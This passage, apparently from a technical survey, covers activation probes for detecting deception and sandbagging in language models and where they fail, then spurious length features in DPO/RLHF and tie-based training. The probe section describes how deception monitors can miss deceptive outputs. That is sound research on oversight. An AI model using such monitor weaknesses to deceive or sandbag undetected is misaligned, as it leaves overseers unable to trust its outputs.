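| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

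On the remaining dataset, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left less room for improvement.

The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect deception in the new settings. The probe can even learn good enough weights from the role-play labels, provided it cannot use the misleading directions. This resembles last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, where the features were adequate but the classifier weighted them badly.

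The search does not solve the practical problem, however, because it needs target labels, and training on those labels directly worked slightly better. Choosing the components with the most variance failed on both difficult datasets. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did no better than using all the activations, so the most heavily weighted directions were not the ones that transferred.

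Yoo and Skapars had some success choosing components without target labels. They showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and asked it to describe how the two groups differed and rate how well that difference would generalise. Using the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. The experiments cover one model, one layer and one training dataset, so it is unclear how often such ratings would help.

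*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using probes for whether a statement is true. When a model always answers truthfully, its answer matches the true answer, so a probe can learn to detect either. Probes trained only in such contexts had an AUROC near zero when the model was deceptive, meaning they ranked nearly all false statements above true ones. Probes trained on both truthful and deceptive contexts reached 1.000. The near-zero score came from training data that did not separate the truth from the model's output, not from the model ceasing to represent the truth.

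The composition of the training data also matters for previously published probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight and finds that they differ most in their training data. Some probes presented as deception detectors had effectively learned from examples of lying, which is narrower than deception.

### Probes trained on very few positive examples

Real examples of a model deceiving its users may be rare, while examples of normal behaviour are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, 2025) tested whether to keep all the normal (negative) examples or discard most of them to balance the classes. They used an email spam dataset with 1,750 negative examples and a dishonesty benchmark with 340. For linear probes, they weighted the loss to give both classes equal influence.

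With 1 to 10 positive examples, keeping all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007. Class imbalance is therefore not harmful if the loss compensates for it, and the extra negatives can help a probe learn how normal examples vary.

The benefit mostly disappeared when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text-message spam. Keeping all the negatives changed AUROC by +0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and −0.011 with 50 to 150. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate (the share of spam caught when the probe wrongly flags 1% of normal messages) fell by 0.031 and 0.059, respectively. More normal emails help a probe learn what normal emails look like, but not which signs of email spam also apply to text messages.

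The imbalance here is between the classes. In the CelebA experiment, where discarding majority examples helped, the discarded examples instead supported a spurious correlation within the classes.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. Using ten or twenty times as many positives made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the language model's writing style, which would be a new spurious feature.

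### Spurious features in preference learning

Developers also train language models on preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly, with the loss

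log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = β·(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began, and β is a constant. This is ordinary cross-entropy with margin m, where each example is a pair of responses.

Length is a typical spurious feature. If better responses also tend to be longer, a model can learn to favour length. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this for models in which r is a weighted sum of features. Let Δ be the list of feature differences between the preferred and rejected responses, and w the change in the model's weights, so that m = β·w·Δ. When margins are small, the slope of the loss is nearly a straight line, and the best weights satisfy

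Σw = (2/β)·μ, where μ = average of Δ and Σ = average of ΔΔᵀ

They prove that w almost always includes some weight on spurious features if the preferred responses have more (or less) of those features on average, or if differences in spurious features correlate with differences in core features. The exceptions require an exact coincidence in μ and Σ. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not help, because μ and Σ describe the whole distribution. The same result applies to the reward model in RLHF.

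The reason is similar to the problem with equal margins. When the margin m is near zero, the loss is approximately log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. This approximation is lowest at m = 2, so minimizing it pushes every pair towards the same margin. When some pairs differ more in quality than others, a spurious feature can help even out the margins.

For a two-feature example, suppose annotators always prefer the better response. It is better by 0.5 in half the pairs and by 1.5 in the rest. Independently of this, it is longer by 1 in 90% of pairs and shorter by 1 in the other 10%. With β = 1, the averages give two equations:

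1.25·w_quality + 0.8·w_length = 2

0.8·w_quality + w_length = 1.6

The solution is w_quality = 1.18 and w_length = 0.66. If one response is better by 0.5 but shorter by 1, its margin is 0.59 − 0.66 = −0.07, so the model scores the worse response higher, although no annotator preferred a worse response.

The phrase "even with unlimited data" needs some care because the theorem uses the approximate loss, and the approximation is poor for the largest margins in this example, which reach 2.4. Under the exact loss, the weights would keep growing and slowly approach the max-margin direction, which ignores length in this example. The exact loss also gives zero spurious weight with unlimited data if annotators' choice probabilities are a logistic function of the core features alone, because logistic regression then recovers the true weights.

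Moya and colleagues simulated annotators of this last kind. The spurious weights rose above the predicted level and then drifted down, but stayed above it even after 15,000 steps. The theorem is therefore most informative about short training runs that keep the model close to its starting point.

The choice of data can also create spurious features. One simple way to make preference pairs is to label every response from a stronger model as better than the weaker model's response. Any quirk that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares this method with one that uses a pool of models and a separate judge. Accuracy on the training preferences differed by about 27% between the two methods, which the paper attributes to extra signals in the data from the single pair of models that the trained model exploits.

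### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features. Each tie gets a random label, so either response is equally likely to count as the preferred one, and the loss function stays the same. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

½·log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½·log(1 + e^m)

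This is lowest at m = 0. Since the core features are equal, only the spurious features contribute to m, and the model can reach m = 0 across varied ties only by giving those features no weight. Ties therefore act like a penalty on only the spurious weights.

In the two-feature example, ties add only to the coefficient of w_length in the second equation. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the margin for a response that is better by 0.5 but shorter by 1.

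| Ties in the training data | w_quality | w_length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| 25%, lengths differ by 1 | 1.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 50%, lengths differ by 1 | 1.46 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 25%, lengths differ by 3 | 1.54 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

A few ties with a large difference in length work better here than many ties with a small difference. The weight on quality rises because length no longer partly substitutes for it.

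With several spurious features, the proof that ties reduce reliance on them needs an extra assumption, roughly that adding ties does not strengthen the pressure to use those features. Without this assumption, reducing the weight on one feature could increase the weight on another that correlates with it.

### Experiments with ties

Moya and colleagues first tested ties on linear models, where the spurious weights shrank about as much as the theory predicts. They then trained a small neural network whose inputs mixed core and spurious features nonlinearly. Its accuracy on test data with the spurious correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of the training data, accuracy reached about 70%.

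Finally, they used DPO to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees were spurious. In training, these details correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's true value. The table gives accuracy (%) with 30% ties. In "high-contrast" ties, one hotel had the best spurious details and the other had the worst, while in "low-contrast" ties the details still correlated with the small remaining difference in value.

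| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| High-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

Models trained with ties saw more pairs, but the extra pairs probably do not explain the gain, because the two kinds of tie gave quite different results under the reversed correlation. In a separate test over five runs, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11.4 points when ties made up just 10% of the data. The models still relied somewhat on the spurious details. A model that ignored them should be about equally accurate in all three columns, but even with high-contrast ties, accuracy ranged from 83% to 92%.

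These results are encouraging, but they come from a small model and an artificial task in which the researchers knew the true value of every hotel and which details were spurious. The researchers did not test whether ties reduce sycophancy or a preference for long answers in a model trained on real human preferences.

Some ties are also more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculate that a tie changes the weights in proportion to tanh(m/2) times the difference in spurious features, where m is the margin between the model's scores for the two responses. A tie between responses that the model already scores equally therefore has no effect, and some ties can increase overall reliance on spurious features. The paper's simplest selection rule keeps the ties with the largest absolute margins, which requires only running the model on each pair.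 In linear models, neural networks and language models, the paper's rules reduced reliance about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

### What ties require

Tie training works by changing the dataset so that the correlation is weaker, which makes it closer to balancing groups than to changing the loss. But balancing groups requires someone to name the spurious feature and label it in every example, while a tie requires only a judgement that two responses are equally good. If the two responses differ in a feature that nobody has thought of, training on the tie can still reduce the model's reliance on that feature.

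Developers could instead collect pairs in which the better response has less of the spurious feature, like the minority examples in Waterbirds. Each such pair can correct the model more strongly than a tie, but developers have to know which feature to target. Too many of these pairs could also teach the model to avoid the feature, whereas a tie stops affecting the model when the margin reaches zero.

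A more serious problem is that annotators can be biased when they judge two responses to be equal. Suppose they mistake each extra unit of length for half a unit of quality. They would call two responses equal when one is longer by 1 and worse by 0.5. A model with weights of 1 on quality and 0.5 on length gives this pair a margin of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so training on it would preserve the annotators' mistake. More careful annotators could find better ties and reduce the model's reliance on features that mislead hasty annotators, but ties cannot correct an error that the careful annotators also make.
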